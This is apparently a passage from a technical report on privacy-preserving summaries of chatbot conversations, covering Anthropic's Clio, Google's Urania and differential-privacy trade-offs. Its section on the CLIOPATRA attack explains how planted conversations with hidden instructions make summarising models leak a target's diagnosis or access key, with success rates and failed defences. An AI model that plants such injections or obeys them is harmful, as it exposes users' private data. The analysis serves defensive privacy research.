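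For these safety searches, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. It can also link the results to individual accounts, and authorised reviewers can read flagged conversations. In research runs, Anthropic promises that employees can't access raw conversations and never analyse a specific individual. The misuse cases therefore don't show that fully protected summaries are enough to catch an abuser.

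Clio also helps Anthropic check its misuse classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how worrying a model judged the group to be, and found a correlation of 0.71. Where the two disagreed, they found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and often missed translations of sexual content. They suspect that personal details caused the false alarms about job applications. If so, redacting those details might reduce the false alarms, but replacing them with realistic substitutes, as Prεεmpt does, probably wouldn't.

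Clio can't reliably find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic also doesn't automatically ban accounts based on their group, since some members may be innocent.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Clio had become Anthropic Insights and that three outside teams had used it for research, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations but received only group descriptions and counts. When Anthropic finds violations of its rules through such studies, it routinely passes the grouped data to its Safeguards team.

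### What CLIOPATRA extracted

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an outsider could use the published descriptions to learn one person's diagnosis. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, as well as which models Clio uses, the minimum group size and a list of possible diseases. The attacker can open accounts and send their own conversations, but can't read anyone else's.

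The attacker creates many conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio will group them together. These conversations contain hidden instructions meant to make Clio's models repeat the target's details in the group description. The minimum group size is supposed to hide each person among many others, but the attacker wrote all the other conversations in the group.

Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats and attacked 100 artificial medical chats, one at a time. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. A language model given only these details, without Clio's output, guessed the disease correctly for 22% of the targets. The table shows the results with Clio's output. In the last two columns, the attacker guessed only when a description appeared to reveal the disease.

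| Models used to run Clio | Correct when guessing for every target | Targets for which the attacker made a confident guess | Confident guesses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% is for Qwen, but Anthropic runs Clio on Claude. The Claude models in the test, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind current ones.

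Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio used Claude, the share of targets with a confident guess fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The confident guesses among 100,000 chats were still all correct.

The attack also recovered the user's secret access key from 56 of 100 artificial coding requests. The requests told the model to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made it easier to extract.

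### Defences that failed and defences that helped

The first model did not reliably omit private details when told to. When that model was Claude, 49% of its summaries of the medical chats still included the disease. Annamalai and colleagues left the final privacy check out of the main attack and tested it separately on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The check flagged none of them, even with a stronger model, and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. The model's stated reasoning was often that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common information.

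Removing duplicate messages or suspicious descriptions may not help much either. When Annamalai and colleagues varied the planted messages and disguised the output, the share of targets with a confident guess fell only from 26% to 25% with Claude.

Simple safeguards work better against accidental leaks. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted email addresses and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then published summaries of groups of conversations, with quoted examples. The strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained them. A minimum group size of 25, combined with redaction, stopped every leak but removed 22 of the 54 published groups. The redaction software already had patterns matching the planted strings, so this was an easy test.

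Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London audit its own release. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the researchers spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. But they worked from finished descriptions, so they couldn't test what would happen if someone planted conversations beforehand.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted messages would have to get through random sampling and human review. The target's conversation would also have to be in the sample. If a study sampled one conversation in 400, an attacker would need to send about 20,000 messages to get 49 into it, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included.

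Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn the study's design in advance. They also cite reports of malicious users sending very large numbers of conversations. The attack is a poor way to learn one chosen person's diagnosis from a large study, but Clio's design can't rule it out.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. This would force an attacker to plant more messages and could also make the target harder to expose. If the minimum were 1,000 and the model still read only 50 conversations to describe each group, it would read the target's conversation 5% of the time.

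### Urania's noisy keywords

Google's Urania uses differential privacy to limit what the descriptions can reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe its four main steps:

1. Software adds noise while finding the centres of the groups, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
3. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts.
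4. A model writes a description using only the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

The last step is post-processing, so it couldn't weaken the guarantee even if the model obeyed an attacker's instructions. By composition, the total ε is the sum of the budgets for the noisy steps.

To measure how much Urania's privacy protection degraded its results, Liu and colleagues checked how many topics it shared with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. The total privacy budgets below include the budget for choosing the keyword list.

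| Total ε per conversation | Approximate number of groups | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | not given | 0.907 |
| 17 | 3,700 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 3,300 | 0.461 |
| 8 | not given | 0.271 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.078 |

Much of the loss came from the first step, which found fewer useful groups as the noise increased. A language model still chose Urania's descriptions over the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average when the model rated them separately.

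Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, deliberately making the test hard for it by using the list of diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, 15–51% of the attacker's confident guesses were correct, depending on the models. At ε = 50, the range was 58–100%, compared with 100% for Clio. Kairouz also co-wrote the Urania paper.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. Random sampling helps make such a small ε possible, because most conversations never enter the analysis. The researchers studied image generation, not misuse, and they couldn't read the conversations to check the model's labels.

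### Noise at the provider or on the device

Unlike LDP, Urania needs a trusted curator. The user has to trust Google with the original conversation, and its privacy guarantee covers only the published descriptions.

In return for that trust, central noise gives much more accurate totals. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts take part in a phishing campaign, and the provider wants to count them. At ε = ln 3, as in the salary survey, a curator can add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 to the total. If each device instead randomises its own answer with two coin flips, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 866. The curator would easily detect the campaign, but a provider that received only the randomised answers couldn't distinguish it from chance.

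Central noise can still hide rare events. At Urania's strictest setting, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about seven, so a keyword from three conversations could easily disappear. But the provider's other monitors still have access to the original prompts and may catch those three conversations individually. If the device adds the noise instead, all of the provider's monitors receive only the rewritten text.

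Google also has a system that adds noise centrally but requires less trust in the provider. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use for AI features that run on people's devices. According to slides published by USENIX, a model analyses the data inside protected hardware, which releases only aggregate statistics that meet set privacy conditions. Users have to trust the hardware and its software, but the provider's staff don't need to see the original text.

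### Why a private summary can't name an abuser

If a provider used a differentially private report to decide which accounts to ban, and the privacy guarantee covered everything a user contributes, the limit on misuse monitors derived earlier would apply to the report too.

At ε = 1, a report that would name an account one time in 1,000 without using any of its conversations can name it at most 2.7 times in 1,000 after using them all. A report that reliably named abusers would therefore have to name accounts almost as often when it had used none of their conversations.

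Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not one user. An account with 1,000 conversations at ε = 5 each has a total budget of 5,000, which offers no meaningful protection. A prolific spammer might therefore stand out, but so might someone who discusses an illness with a chatbot every day.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a way to hide everything a user contributes. The software adds up each user's contribution to a fixed list of topics and scales it down if it exceeds a limit. It then adds enough noise to hide a contribution as large as the limit. A spammer who sends 10,000 messages from one account can't count for more than the limit, but an operator with 40 accounts can contribute up to 40 times as much.

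A provider can thus learn from a private report that a campaign exists, but it has to return to the original conversations to find the people behind it. The report's privacy guarantee doesn't cover that investigation. With local rewriting, the provider has no originals, but each rewritten prompt still comes from an identifiable account. The provider can act against that account if the remaining text contains enough evidence.

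### Summarising prompts that are already rewritten

A limited search found no published study that ran Clio, Urania or a similar system on prompts that privacy software had rewritten on users' devices. Liu and colleagues mention combining Urania with LDP only as future work. Annamalai and colleagues used public chats with some personal details redacted, but the collection's publishers redacted them after receiving the text.

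Pseudonymised prompts would probably work with Clio, since its first model is supposed to leave out names anyway. Paraphrases should also cause little trouble if they keep the meaning, because Clio doesn't rely on matching words. Stronger noise could lead Clio to put conversations in the wrong groups. If the software changed "diagnosed with depression" to "diagnosed with evanston", as in the earlier example, Clio might not count the conversation as one about mental health.

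Local rewriting could also make the CLIOPATRA attack harder. Prεεmpt would randomise the age that the attacker uses to match the target, but leave the symptoms and diagnosis unchanged. If the device's rewriting satisfied LDP for the whole prompt, the same guarantee would cover Clio's descriptions, whatever conversations an attacker planted. But as with reconstruction, the guarantee would be weak at budgets that keep prompts readable.
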